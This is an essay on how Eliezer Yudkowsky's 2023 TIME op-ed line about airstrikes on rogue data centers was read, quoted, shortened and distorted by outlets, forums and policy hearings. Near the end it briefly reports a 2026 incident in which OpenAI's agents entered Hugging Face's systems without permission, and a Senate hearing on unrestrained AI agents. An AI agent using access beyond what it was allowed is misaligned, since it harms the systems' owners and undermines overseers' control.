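# How opponents of AI safety used Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 line about airstrikes on data centers

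## The 2023 op-ed and what its airstrike sentence says

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who argues that machines much smarter than people would, by default, kill everyone on Earth. On 29 March 2023, TIME magazine published his op-ed "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He asked governments to agree to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems, everywhere and indefinitely. If a country outside the agreement built the machines for such training anyway, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Opponents of AI safety have quoted those words ever since in headlines, investors' essays and, by 2026, arguments over whether the people who warn about AI form a violent movement. Much of the dispute is about the wording, which is examined phrase by phrase below.

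TIME's page *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes the op-ed's author as a decision theorist (someone who studies how to choose rationally) who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit in California. He has worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people want, and TIME says he is widely regarded as a founder of the field. He later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, a book whose title fairly summarizes the op-ed's premise.

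### The pause letter and why Yudkowsky did not sign it

The op-ed was a reply to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. In the letter, published in late March 2023, the institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), lists some of the signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Connor Leahy of Conjecture and Emad Mostaque of Stability. Business Insider counted 1,125 names when it reported on the op-ed.

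Yudkowsky wrote that he respected everyone who had signed the letter and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. He declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He worried about what happens after AI surpasses humans, while the letter focused on AI that could compete with them. He guessed that making such a system safe could take at least half as long as the sixty-odd years since AI research began, which would be thirty years or more.

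He also thought that researchers could not proceed by trial and error, as engineers usually do, because a failed first attempt would leave nobody to correct it. He wrote that OpenAI planned to have some future AI do the safety research, and that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had no plan at all. According to him, many researchers privately expected a catastrophe, but each kept working because the others would carry on regardless. He thought people inside the industry could not stop on their own, so he wanted the rest of humanity to step in.

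### The proposed policy

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. If the United States went first, he thought China needed to see that it was not seeking an advantage. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on biology problems and never on text from the internet, but said he would drop it immediately if it complicated matters.

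In a single paragraph, Yudkowsky proposes that governments shut down all the large training runs and all the large GPU clusters, the warehouses of specialised chips on which companies train their most capable models. Governments would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system. The cap would have to come down over the years, because better algorithms get the same ability out of less computing. Governments would immediately make international agreements to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad, and they would track every GPU sold. Tracking makes the other measures enforceable, because a government that knows where the chips went can tell who is assembling a cluster.

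On enforcement, Yudkowsky's paragraph goes straight from counting chips to bombing a data center. He set out no intermediate steps such as inspections, fines or trade sanctions.

### The airstrike sentence in five elements

The sentence is a conditional. If intelligence shows that "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster", governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should be willing to carry out the airstrike. It has five elements:

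1. States carry out the strike.
2. The trigger is a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster.
3. The target is that data center.
4. The means is an airstrike.
5. The speaker is one author.

The first element of the list names states, but Yudkowsky wrote the sentence as a command without a subject. The context implies states, because only governments sign multinational agreements, have intelligence services and get into shooting conflicts "between nations". A reader who sees only the last nine words has to infer who would act, though the word "airstrike" still suggests a government, since private individuals rarely have the means to carry one out.

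Construction alone is enough to trigger a strike. Yudkowsky did not require that anyone had trained a dangerous model in the building, or planned to. The sentence also has no size threshold, although the measures before it concern only large clusters. But the condition presupposes an agreement that the country is outside of, and no such agreement existed in March 2023, so nobody could have acted on the sentence the day it appeared without ignoring its opening clause.

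The builder of the "rogue" data center in the sentence is a country, not a terrorist cell or a renegade company. The strike would target only the data center, not laboratory offices, researchers or executives. Data centers in countries that have joined the agreement are also excluded, since a member state would close its own clusters by law.

"Be willing to" expresses readiness, not an order to attack, and readers pointed this out almost immediately. On the night of publication, jacquesthibs (2023) posted long excerpts on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, and commenters began to argue. One of them, Daniel Eth, wrote that the op-ed asked governments to adopt a clear policy in advance and did not call for any particular strike now. He expected that if the major powers had agreed to a moratorium, they would try diplomacy first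 and then economic sanctions, and that small countries would probably give way. This is a sensible guess about how governments behave, but the op-ed does not mention those intermediate steps.

Yudkowsky was speaking for himself in a magazine's opinion pages, explaining why he would not sign a letter that more than a thousand other people had signed. His standing makes it reasonable to ask others in the field whether they agree with him, but they are not responsible for what he wrote.

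### What is extreme on any reading

Even on a careful reading, the proposal is not mild. Treaties ordinarily bind only the states that join them. Yudkowsky proposed that an alliance use force against a country that had never joined, for doing something it had never promised not to do. He wrote of the moratorium being "violated" in such a case, as though it bound every country from the start.

David Mathers raised this in the comments under jacquesthibs's post. Rob Bensinger had defended the op-ed as a case for international treaties "with teeth", and Mathers answered that attacking a country whether or not it has signed is not a way of enforcing a treaty. Eth asked in reply whether a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and then flagrantly disregarded it wouldn't expect retaliation from the members, possibly military. Perhaps it would, but a GPU cluster, unlike a stockpile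 of plague, is a weapon only to someone who already accepts Yudkowsky's view of what will come out of it.

Another commenter, JWS, offered two precedents. Israeli jets destroyed an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007, and neither raid led to open war. Jason replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Iraq and Syria had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Israel had not. The raids show that a state will sometimes bomb a building to stop a technology, but they are poor precedents for an alliance imposing its treaty on a country outside it, and they are not precedents for doing so to Russia or China.

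That last case alarmed the press. According to Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, the countries that matter are the United States and China, and war would certainly follow if either bombed a data center in the other.

Whether such a risk could ever be worth taking depends mostly on *p*, the probability that the training run would kill everyone. Let *q* be the probability that a strike to stop the run would set off a nuclear war, and *f* the fraction of humanity that war would kill. Counting only people now alive, the strike leads to fewer deaths on average if *p* is larger than *q* × *f*. Yudkowsky put *p* close to 1, which favors the strike under almost any assumption about the war. If *p* is instead 1 percent, *q* is 10 percent and *f* is a third, the strike kills more than three times as many people as it saves, on average. The formula is also biased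 toward the strike, because it assumes that the intelligence is right, that the bombs stop the project and that nobody rebuilds it deeper underground.

Readers on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, reached the same conclusion without the algebra. In a thread that borrows the op-ed's title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one commenter put the risk of ruin at about 1 percent and thought nearly everyone would call the proposals deranged at those odds but support them at 50 percent or more. Another disagreed about the low figure, arguing that 1 percent of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify several decades of safety research. That is true, but airstrikes are much harder to justify than research.

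### The nuclear-risk sentence

The op-ed's next paragraph contains its other notorious sentence, which people often confuse with the airstrike sentence. In it, Yudkowsky asked governments to make explicit in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wanted the allies that have nuclear weapons to say openly that they would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if the danger from large training runs could not be reduced without it.

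The elements of the airstrike sentence fit this one poorly. Yudkowsky is again the only author, and the actors are again states, here the allied ones that have nuclear weapons. He asked them to declare that they would accept a danger. The sentence includes no target and no weapon for them to use, and its only trigger is the condition that the risk be necessary.

A government can accept a risk of nuclear exchange without intending to use nuclear weapons. It does so, for example, when it sends arms to a country at war with a nuclear power. Yudkowsky did not specify who might fire first, but given the airstrike sentence, the obvious candidate is the country whose data center the allies have just bombed with conventional weapons. He confirmed on 31 March that he had meant this.

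Vice went further than the op-ed. Its article opens with the claim that Yudkowsky wanted countries to use the threat of nuclear war, and soon adds that he wanted them to threaten to "nuke" those who would not stop. The nuclear-risk sentence, which the article later quotes in full, contains no such threat. The headline, about nuclear war being preferable to advanced AI, is more accurate. Yudkowsky did rank nuclear war as preferable to extinction, which implies he would choose it over extinction if forced to. But this means preferring nuclear war to "developing advanced AI" only if one accepts his premise that the development leads to extinction.

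TIME may have encouraged this reading. Its page lists the article under a milder headline, "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough", next to an animated picture with the file name "AI-mushroom-cloud".

### Which text TIME printed

Copies of the op-ed differ in one place, two sentences before the call to track GPUs. jacquesthibs's excerpts, timestamped 23:30 on 29 March 2023, have "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". The LessWrong thread has the same wording, but its excerpts and introductory remarks are also the same, so it adds little independent evidence. Vice and Futurism, which both reported on the article in TIME, quote the shorter "No exceptions for governments and militaries." The full text that Yudkowsky had others republish, with his notes of 30 and 31 March added at the end, also has the shorter wording.

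TIME was using the shorter wording by the time reporters quoted it, if not before. The longer wording probably appeared on TIME's page for the first few hours before an editor trimmed it, since people who paste an excerpt into a forum do not usually add words in the middle. This is an inference from the copies, not from a correction notice. The difference matters little, because Yudkowsky had already ruled out all exceptions a few lines earlier. The airstrike and nuclear-risk sentences are identical in the forum copies, Vice's quotations and the republished text, so any differences in later quotations did not come from a variant edition.

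### AI safety advocates and accelerationists

AI safety advocates, who campaign or do research to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, have never agreed on how to prevent it, and the op-ed divided them within hours. jacquesthibs, who had posted the excerpts, thought that the plan would fail, damage the field's credibility and alienate possible allies, and that speeding up alignment research might be a better option than long bans. Bensinger called the policy a good one. Mathers thought it was the kind of crazy-sounding scheme that people talk themselves into with a quick expected-value calculation. One LessWrong reader agreed with most of the op-ed and planned to sign the pause letter, but would have preferred a conditional pledge, under which labs and countries stop only once enough others have promised to stop too. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism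 Forum, argues against even the pause.

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most limits on it. Some use the label e/acc, short for effective accelerationism. Their most serious argument is that delaying AI would also lead to deaths. The LessWrong commenter who put the risk at 1 percent, and who thought this view was probably mainstream within e/acc, feared that restrictions would set back life-extending medicine by years or decades, and that hundreds of millions of people or more would die as a result. The same commenter spoke of "GPU imperialism", a reasonable name for the problem of enforcing a treaty against a country that never signed it. Someone else in the thread estimated that a thirty-year ban would mean between 1.9 and 3.8 billion deaths from ageing. The upper figure looks much too high, since about 60 million people a year now die of all causes, and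 the argument also assumes that only a superhuman AI could cure ageing. A more modest version of the argument was common in those weeks. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) cites Matt Parlmer, founder of the machine-tool firm GenFab, who objected that a shutdown would deprive sick people of treatments that AI research might find.

Many of the op-ed's critics belong to neither camp. The Vice article dismisses extinction by AI as a fantasy, but criticizes Yudkowsky for overlooking harms that AI already causes, such as police facial recognition that has put innocent Black people in jail. It argues that someone should address those harms.

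## What was quoted at the White House briefing of 30 March 2023

Within a day of the op-ed's publication, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted its words "literally everyone on Earth will die" at the White House briefing. Neither Doocy nor the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, mentioned airstrikes or any other use of force while they discussed AI. People often wrongly remember the briefing as the moment the airstrike sentence reached the US government.

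### The exchange

The briefing began at 2:32 on a Thursday afternoon with Russia's detention of Wall Street Journal reporter Evan Gershkovich, a shooting that had killed children at a Nashville school three days earlier, and an accident that had just killed nine soldiers. In the official White House transcript, AI comes up well into the hour, right after a question about whether President Biden would throw the first pitch at a baseball game. The transcript labels every reporter "Q", but Jean-Pierre addressed the one who asked about AI as Peter. *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, a report by his network, Fox News, gives his full name.

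Doocy started with the pause letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks in AI and wanted the government to regulate it. He asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, already dealt with a number of the letter's concerns, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way to give the federal government a single approach to AI. The blueprint is a set of five nonbinding principles on matters such as data privacy and algorithmic discrimination, and nothing in it would stop a training run.

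Doocy then turned to the op-ed, saying that according to "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", everyone would die unless AI development was paused indefinitely. He introduced the six words as a quotation and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" People in the room laughed, including Jean-Pierre, who told him that his delivery was "quite something".

"It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She didn't answer the question, and told him she could say only that a comprehensive process was in place. She added that the White House had seen the letter and understood its concerns, though Doocy was no longer asking about it.

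Doocy's last question was whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. Self-awareness has little to do with the op-ed's warning, since a machine could be smart enough to kill everyone without being conscious. Jean-Pierre mentioned the comprehensive process for the fifth time and said the administration was taking the subject very seriously. She then remarked on how dramatically Doocy had described the risks. He asked whether anything was more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying, the room laughed again, and she thanked him "for the drama" and moved on. The next reporter went back to Gershkovich, apologizing for raising "a little more serious topic".

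The biggest joke was Doocy's understatement, and Jean-Pierre's remarks were about his performance. She never said whether the prediction was true, so the laughter was not the administration's verdict on Yudkowsky.

### What Doocy left out

Doocy quoted six words from the op-ed without naming Yudkowsky or TIME. He also changed the claim slightly. Yudkowsky had called everyone's death "the most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, while Doocy presented it as the certain result of not pausing. The two claims are close, because Yudkowsky thought that without a halt somebody would build such an AI, and his next sentence called the outcome obvious. But Doocy left out the word "likely", which was the claim's only hedge.

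The transcript has two gaps in the AI exchange, each marked "(inaudible)". Neither could contain the airstrike sentence. The first falls in the middle of Doocy's question about the pause letter, before he had brought up the op-ed, and the second falls in his closing joke about drama, where there is room for only a word or two. Military force came up elsewhere in the briefing, unrelated to data centers, when another reporter asked whether Iran should face harsher consequences for attacks on American troops in Syria.

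It's a little surprising that Doocy didn't quote the airstrike sentence. He worked for a network hostile to the administration, and the White House is one of the few places where a reporter can put such a proposal to people who could carry it out. The most likely explanation is that he wanted to know whether Biden would regulate AI, and the prediction that everyone would die made that question more urgent and funnier than a detail about enforcing a treaty would have.

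The op-ed therefore reached a national audience as a joke about extinction. Anyone who wanted to dismiss it that afternoon could repeat its prediction in a deadpan voice, without calling Yudkowsky violent. His sympathizers also thought the clip showed the op-ed being ridiculed. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the thread *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* reported that the op-ed had "made it to the White House Press Briefing." Hoping for a better ending, the reader compared the scene to *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 film in which astronomers warn of an approaching comet and nobody in power takes them seriously.

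That comment may also help explain the false memory. The op-ed did come up at the briefing, and someone who later knows it only for its airstrike sentence will naturally assume that this was the part that came up.

### How three outlets reported it

Fox News ran the most sober account of the three, even though its own correspondent had told the jokes. Its story is about the White House staying uninvolved while members of Congress from both parties called for oversight of AI. It mentions that Jean-Pierre laughed but not that the room did. It is the only one of the three reports to name Yudkowsky, and it restores the words that Doocy had cut, including "the most likely result". It quotes his demand that the moratorium be "indefinite and worldwide", but not the airstrike sentence, which belongs to the same set of proposals. Whoever wrote the story had probably read that sentence and decided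 not to use it. Fox News also asked the National Security Council, which advises the president on defense and foreign policy, what it thought of a moratorium, and got no reply in more than 24 hours.

Mediaite, a site that covers the news media, treated the exchange as comedy. Its headline, which begins *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*, goes on to mention the slaughter of all life on Earth in a "Robot Apocalypse". The only violence it mentions is by robots, not airstrikes. The site's own transcript starts from Doocy's second question, so it omits his first, about regulation, and the only substantive answer.

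The Independent's report, Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (2023), is more earnest and less accurate. Asher put Doocy's paraphrase about an indefinite pause in quotation marks, as though the expert had written it. He also reported Jean-Pierre as referring to "the letter from the institute" when the only institute he had mentioned so far was Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so a reader could easily conclude that it had written the pause letter. Further down, Asher correctly attributed the letter to the Future of Life Institute. He gave some history of Yudkowsky's institute and its donors but never mentioned Yudkowsky.

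The briefing took place on Thursday, as Fox News reported, though Asher and Mediaite both put it on Friday. The transcript confirms that it was Thursday, because Jean-Pierre spoke of Monday's Nashville shooting as three days old. She also wished the reporters a great weekend at the end, which may have caused the mistake.

Vice's article about nuclear war came out on the Friday, after Doocy had asked his questions. The write-ups of the briefing came later. Asher's appeared on Saturday, and Fox News can't have finished its story before Friday afternoon, given how long it had waited for a comment. By then the airstrike sentence was circulating as news, but none of the three outlets included it in its report of the briefing.

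### Official proceedings since then

Searches of later White House briefings, congressional hearings and Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, found no use of the airstrike sentence. The searches covered only part of these very large records, so somebody may well have quoted it. But it is missing from several places where an opponent of AI safety advocates had good reason to use it.

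On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held a Senate forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". It was part of a series in which senators heard from people who work on AI. Schumer told reporters that the panelists had taken a calmer approach to the danger, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*.

Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was among those who gave the senators a written statement. Casado (2023), in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, put "The Threat of AI Doomerism" first on his list of dangers. He complained that many people were loudly predicting the end of humanity with little or no data, and that they might frighten lawmakers into rules that would stifle innovation. He didn't name anyone or accuse anyone of wanting violence. He objected to the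 lack of evidence, but he was careless with evidence himself, and falsely told the senators that the industry had recently solved the problem of explaining how AI models reason.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, came closer. Omaar (2023) named Yudkowsky, but only to say that his and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe had drawn criticism. Her complaint was about apocalyptic language, and the airstrike sentence would have been a strong example, but she didn't use it. She compared talk of "God-like AI" to the old fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Even so, she thought that policymakers couldn't know which experts were right and should prepare for the possibility of very capable AI. She suggested a research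 institute to watch for its arrival, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial life.

Bourgon, the head of Yudkowsky's institute, told senators at the same forum that human extinction was the most likely outcome if anyone built smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment (Bourgon, 2023). His prediction was as gloomy as the op-ed's, and much of his policy was the same. He wanted a registry of advanced chips, an international coalition whose members would agree not to build such AI until there was a scientific consensus that it was safe, and a small number of monitored clusters for all the most powerful hardware, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

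Instead of airstrikes on non-signatory countries, Bourgon proposed that the United States and its allies tighten export controls so that those countries could neither import advanced chips nor build the factories to make them. He expected this to make training such systems "essentially impossible" there.

This policy is much easier to present to a senator, and it fills in one of the steps the op-ed skipped, but it doesn't fully replace the last step. Export controls work on a country that needs foreign chips. If a country already has enough chips, or learns to make its own, the coalition has to choose between using force and letting the project go ahead. Bourgon didn't tell the senators which he would prefer. An opponent could have asked him whether he agreed with his colleague about airstrikes, but neither Casado nor Omaar raised the question in their statements.

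Six months later Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, testified to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Thierer (2024) warned against "worst-case thinking" and argued that China would win if policies based on fear held back American AI. He also asked for a moratorium on new AI regulations. His main statement doesn't mention airstrikes, though it cites an article on the threat that "AI safety" posed to American leadership. Perhaps he, Casado and Omaar saw no need for Yudkowsky's sentence. Congress wasn't considering anything like the op-ed's policy, and lawmakers already cared about China and the cost of regulation.

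The tone in Washington did change. In April 2026, the month of the attack on Sam Altman's home, a White House official blamed "doomers". On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI", using "rogue" to describe software, whereas the op-ed had used it to describe a country's data center. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a July incident hung over the hearing. OpenAI's agents had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. The chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined to testify. Senator Gary Peters attended; in 2023 he had told Fox News, for its story on Doocy's questions, that he meant to hold a series of hearings on AI. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, and the senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would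 give China the lead.

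## How headlines and posts shortened the sentence

While Doocy was getting laughs with the op-ed's prediction, other writers picked up its airstrike sentence, but they seldom put the whole sentence where readers would see it first. By the following Tuesday, Mike Solana had reduced the conditional about states to a slogan in the title of his column for the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*. Without inventing a quotation, writers dropped the condition, replaced "airstrike" with "bomb" and changed one data center to all data centers. Some of them printed the full sentence lower on the same page.

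### The Futurism headline beside the original

DatacenterDynamics, a news site for people who build and run data centers, shortened the sentence least. It covered the op-ed in the week it came out. The headline has the exact words about destroying a rogue data center by airstrike, and the article quotes the full conditional. The article opens with a looser paraphrase, that Yudkowsky believes "we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centers", which leaves unclear who "we" are.

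Futurism, which covers technology for a general audience, cut much more, keeping only one of the sentence's five elements, the single author, intact. Its headline said an expert "Calls for Bombing Data Centers". The op-ed, as TIME printed it, made the strike conditional. If intelligence "says that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster", governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

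The headline leaves out the states and the clauses that implied them. Replacing "airstrike" with "bombing" also removes the last hint that Yudkowsky was writing about governments, because private citizens can build bombs. Someone who saw only the headline could easily believe that he wanted his followers to bomb data centers.

The headline also omits the trigger and the treaty it depends on, so the bombing sounds as if it could start that afternoon. "Calls for" has the same effect because it implies that Yudkowsky wants bombing, not just readiness for a case that might never arise.

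The headline also changes the target from "a rogue datacenter" to "Data Centers", which could mean any of them. Most data centers don't train large AI models. They run websites, payment systems and hospital records, so a reader who takes the headline literally will think that Yudkowsky wanted to bomb the infrastructure that runs the internet.

Headline writers have little room, and Futurism does quote the sentence further down, but the article is imprecise too. Its writer says Yudkowsky wants to shut AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase that isn't in the op-ed, and promises "hell to pay" if "anyone", rather than a country, breaks the rules. The writer also split the quotation. TIME had a semicolon before "be willing", so the airstrike depended on the condition before it. Futurism closed the quotation there, inserted "he advised", and began a new sentence with "Be willing to destroy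 a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Those nine words now looked like a complete sentence, which anyone could quote without an ellipsis.

The writer doesn't seem to have meant any harm by this. The article pokes fun at Yudkowsky for mentioning his daughter, but ends by suggesting that his view may be worth hearing.

### Copies of copies

Some outlets apparently worked from other outlets' reports. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* is plainly a rewrite of the DatacenterDynamics article. Both introduce Yudkowsky as the man who popularized "friendly" AI, both describe humanity's future as in the balance, and both contain the same sentence, word for word, about OpenAI's plan to build an AI that helps align other AIs.

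AI Magazine's rewriting distorted the proposal considerably. The article opens with "We may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity", stated in the magazine's own voice. It omits the country outside the agreement, which the earlier article had quoted, and says rogue data centres "should be destroyed by airstrikes if necessary". It also adds its own reason, that data centres are AI's "digital neurological cortices", so destroying AI "would necessitate the obliteration of the data centres that power it". The op-ed has governments close the large clusters by law and reserves bombing for a country that goes on building, whereas AI Magazine presents bombing as the way to get rid of AI.

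Shortened versions dropped attributions as well as conditions. DatacenterDynamics had quoted a tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited Yudkowsky with speeding up the development of advanced AI by getting people interested in it. The rewrite states this as fact and leaves Altman out.

Something similar probably happened in Italian. Gianluca Riccio, writing on the website of the comedian and politician Beppe Grillo, opens with an expert who thinks the only way to stop AI is to bomb the data centers, which presents Yudkowsky's last resort as his whole plan. Riccio describes Yudkowsky as a machine learning researcher who has been giving warnings for more than twenty years, and he names Musk, Wozniak and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang as signatories of the pause letter. Futurism describes Yudkowsky the same way and lists the same three names in the same order.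 If Riccio was working from that article, he translated its short version of the line and added the word "only".

### Two hostile versions

Opponents cut the sentence in different places, and what they kept affected what they objected to. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) appeared in the same week as the op-ed, in a newsletter about old panics over new technology. It calls Yudkowsky a fearmonger and a doomsday cultist, but it keeps the reference to governments, saying he wants them to "destroy… rogue datacenter[s] by airstrike". The quotation starts just after "be willing to", so governments are to carry out strikes rather than just be ready to, and the bracketed "s" turns one data center into several.

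Because the essay keeps governments in the sentence, it is about the harm that governments do. It compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted famines that never came. The governments of India and China took such predictions seriously and responded with forced sterilization and the one-child policy. Whether or not the comparison is fair to Yudkowsky, it addresses what he proposed, which was coercion by states.

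Solana kept less of the sentence and had a different worry. His subtitle describes "the AI doomer suggestion we start bombing data centers". "Start" makes the bombing sound immediate, and "we" could mean anybody. His is the only early headline that attributes the suggestion to doomers in general instead of one person, and its title says smart people agree.

In the column itself, Solana named Yudkowsky and reduced the op-ed to three demands, including one to "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters", even a nuclear power. This version mentions a country again, but as the target. It leaves out the international agreement, so whether the country has joined no longer matters. Solana also added "(whatever it takes here)" to the demand to shut down existing clusters, much as Futurism had added "by any means necessary", though Yudkowsky wrote neither phrase.

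Solana then compared individuals who warn about AI with people who call abortion murder, and said he had only ever believed that the ones who planted pipe bombs at clinics meant it. By that standard, most AI doomers don't believe what they say. He didn't suspect Yudkowsky of planning to arm himself, but he thought some unstable person might take the warnings at face value. He ended by telling Yudkowsky to stop before he got someone killed.

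That fear doesn't depend on a misquotation, because a person convinced that nearby engineers are about to kill everyone could turn violent without having read anything about treaties. The shortened sentence adds the impression that Yudkowsky had already recommended such violence, and Solana wrote that he had moved the debate "in the direction of violence".

The table compares the most prominent short wording in each piece with the original.

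| Wording | Date (2023) | States act | Non-signatory country building a cluster | That data center only | Airstrike | One author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatacenterDynamics, headline | Week of the op-ed | No | Only "rogue" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Futurism, headline | Soon after the op-ed | No | No | No | "Bombing" | Yes |
| Vice, opening summary | 31 March | Yes | No | No | Yes, plus nuclear threats | Yes |
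| Pessimists Archive, quotation | Week of the op-ed | Yes | Only "rogue" | Plural | Yes | Yes |
| Solana, title and subtitle | 4 April | "We" | No | No | "Bomb" | No |
| AI Magazine, headline and first line | After DatacenterDynamics | "We" | Only "rogue" | Plural | "Bomb" | Yes |
| Riccio, first sentence | Probably after Futurism | No | No | No | "Bombing" | Yes |

No short version includes the condition about a non-signatory country. The word "rogue" is a poor substitute, because a reader who hasn't seen the condition can't tell what makes the data center rogue. DatacenterDynamics, Futurism and Vice quote the full conditional in the body of their articles, so their readers could check it.

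Yudkowsky began clarifying the sentence almost at once. On 30 March he answered the charge that he had called for violence by defending the lawful use of force, and on 31 March he denied having suggested nuclear strikes. Vice published on the day of the denial and may well have missed it. But Solana, whose column came out the following Tuesday, knew that Yudkowsky had been explaining himself on Twitter and on Lex Fridman's podcast, and dismissed this as an attempt to "obfuscate".

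### How airstrikes became nuclear strikes

A separate story soon spread that Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons on countries that refused to stop. People assembled it from three things he had written. The first was the airstrike sentence, which doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The second was the nuclear-risk sentence, which refers to a nuclear exchange but doesn't mention an attack or specify who would fire. The third was a remark on Twitter about how many deaths would be tolerable.

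Someone there pointed out that Yudkowsky had "gestured at nuclear risk" and asked, "How many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Yudkowsky answered that there should be enough survivors, living close together, "to form a viable reproductive population, with room to spare", and a lasting supply of food. In that case, he said, humanity would still have a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the tweet because he worried that some people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike.

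The question was an odd one to answer, but Yudkowsky joked around that time that he would "immediately lose all my magic powers" if he ever failed to answer an absurd hypothetical honestly. His answer was about how bad an outcome could get before it was as bad as extinction. The threshold he gave would allow the deaths of nearly everyone alive, but the answer included no plan for killing them. When it is placed next to the two sentences from the op-ed, however, an attack, a nuclear exchange and billions of acceptable deaths seem to fit together. In the merged version, the allies, rather than the country whose data center they have bombed, fire the nuclear weapons.

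A LessWrong reader who discussed the tweet rightly distinguished advocating a first strike from accepting nuclear devastation in exchange for preventing AGI. The reader had seen no evidence that Yudkowsky advocated a first strike, but thought it fair to conclude that he would accept the devastation. Another reader replied that most nuclear powers accept a bargain of this kind. If the only aim were to maximize survivors, a country that saw missiles coming should not fire back, and deterrence works because nobody expects that. The first reader answered that threatening one terrible thing to prevent another is different from preferring it. That seems correct, and the tweet expresses a preference.

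Vice didn't need the tweet to bring up nuclear war. Besides its talk of threatening to "nuke" countries, it wrote that Yudkowsky believed the great powers "should not stop short of a full nuclear exchange" and was willing to kill potentially billions of people. Some of this is carelessness, as the same article misreports his cap on computing power as a cap on "power draw", or electricity. But the op-ed does rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and it sets no limit on what that ranking permits. Yudkowsky hadn't ruled out a reader's inference that a government might therefore start a nuclear war.

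Solana quoted the two sentences in reverse order, which made them look more closely related than they are. He gave the nuclear-risk sentence in full, then the nine words about the airstrike without their condition, so the airstrike looks like an example of the nuclear policy. He didn't draw that false conclusion himself. He asked whether "we" should be willing to bomb a nuclear superpower to avert a speculative apocalypse, which is what Yudkowsky was proposing, except that Solana left out the treaty.

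### Readers who were on his side

Yudkowsky thought people had misread him because somebody had told them what to see. In his 31 March note on Twitter, which a forum user copied below the TIME text, he called the intended meaning "immediately obvious" to anyone reading him fresh. The forums where he had the most sympathizers are a good place to check this.

In a comment on jacquesthibs's Effective Altruism Forum post, someone who had been donating on the edges of that movement for years wrote that Yudkowsky was calling for "literal nuclear strikes and great power war". The commenter disliked the op-ed because they feared it would discredit AI safety and lead to terrorism against GPU clusters or people who work on AI. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky but made a milder version of the same mistake, writing that Yudkowsky wanted a policy backed by whatever force was necessary, "plausibly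 including nuclear", and that this was different from calling for strikes now. When another reader objected that the op-ed contained no such thing, the defender replied that some data centers might be too well protected for ordinary bombs, but withdrew the claim because Yudkowsky had by then denied it.

One LessWrong commenter worried that people would hear "unilaterally bomb data centers", but agreed with another reader that the plan "involves willingness to use nuclear weapons" and thought it important to face that fact. Someone who reposted Yudkowsky's denial on the site doubted that the mistake was as hard to make as he believed, since some LessWrong readers seemed to have made it on their own.

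A few of these people may have picked up the idea on Twitter. But whoever came up with the theory about well-protected data centers seems to have reasoned from the op-ed itself, which doesn't say who would start a nuclear exchange. When Yudkowsky explained the phrase about running "some risk of nuclear exchange", he added "initiated by the other country" in square brackets.

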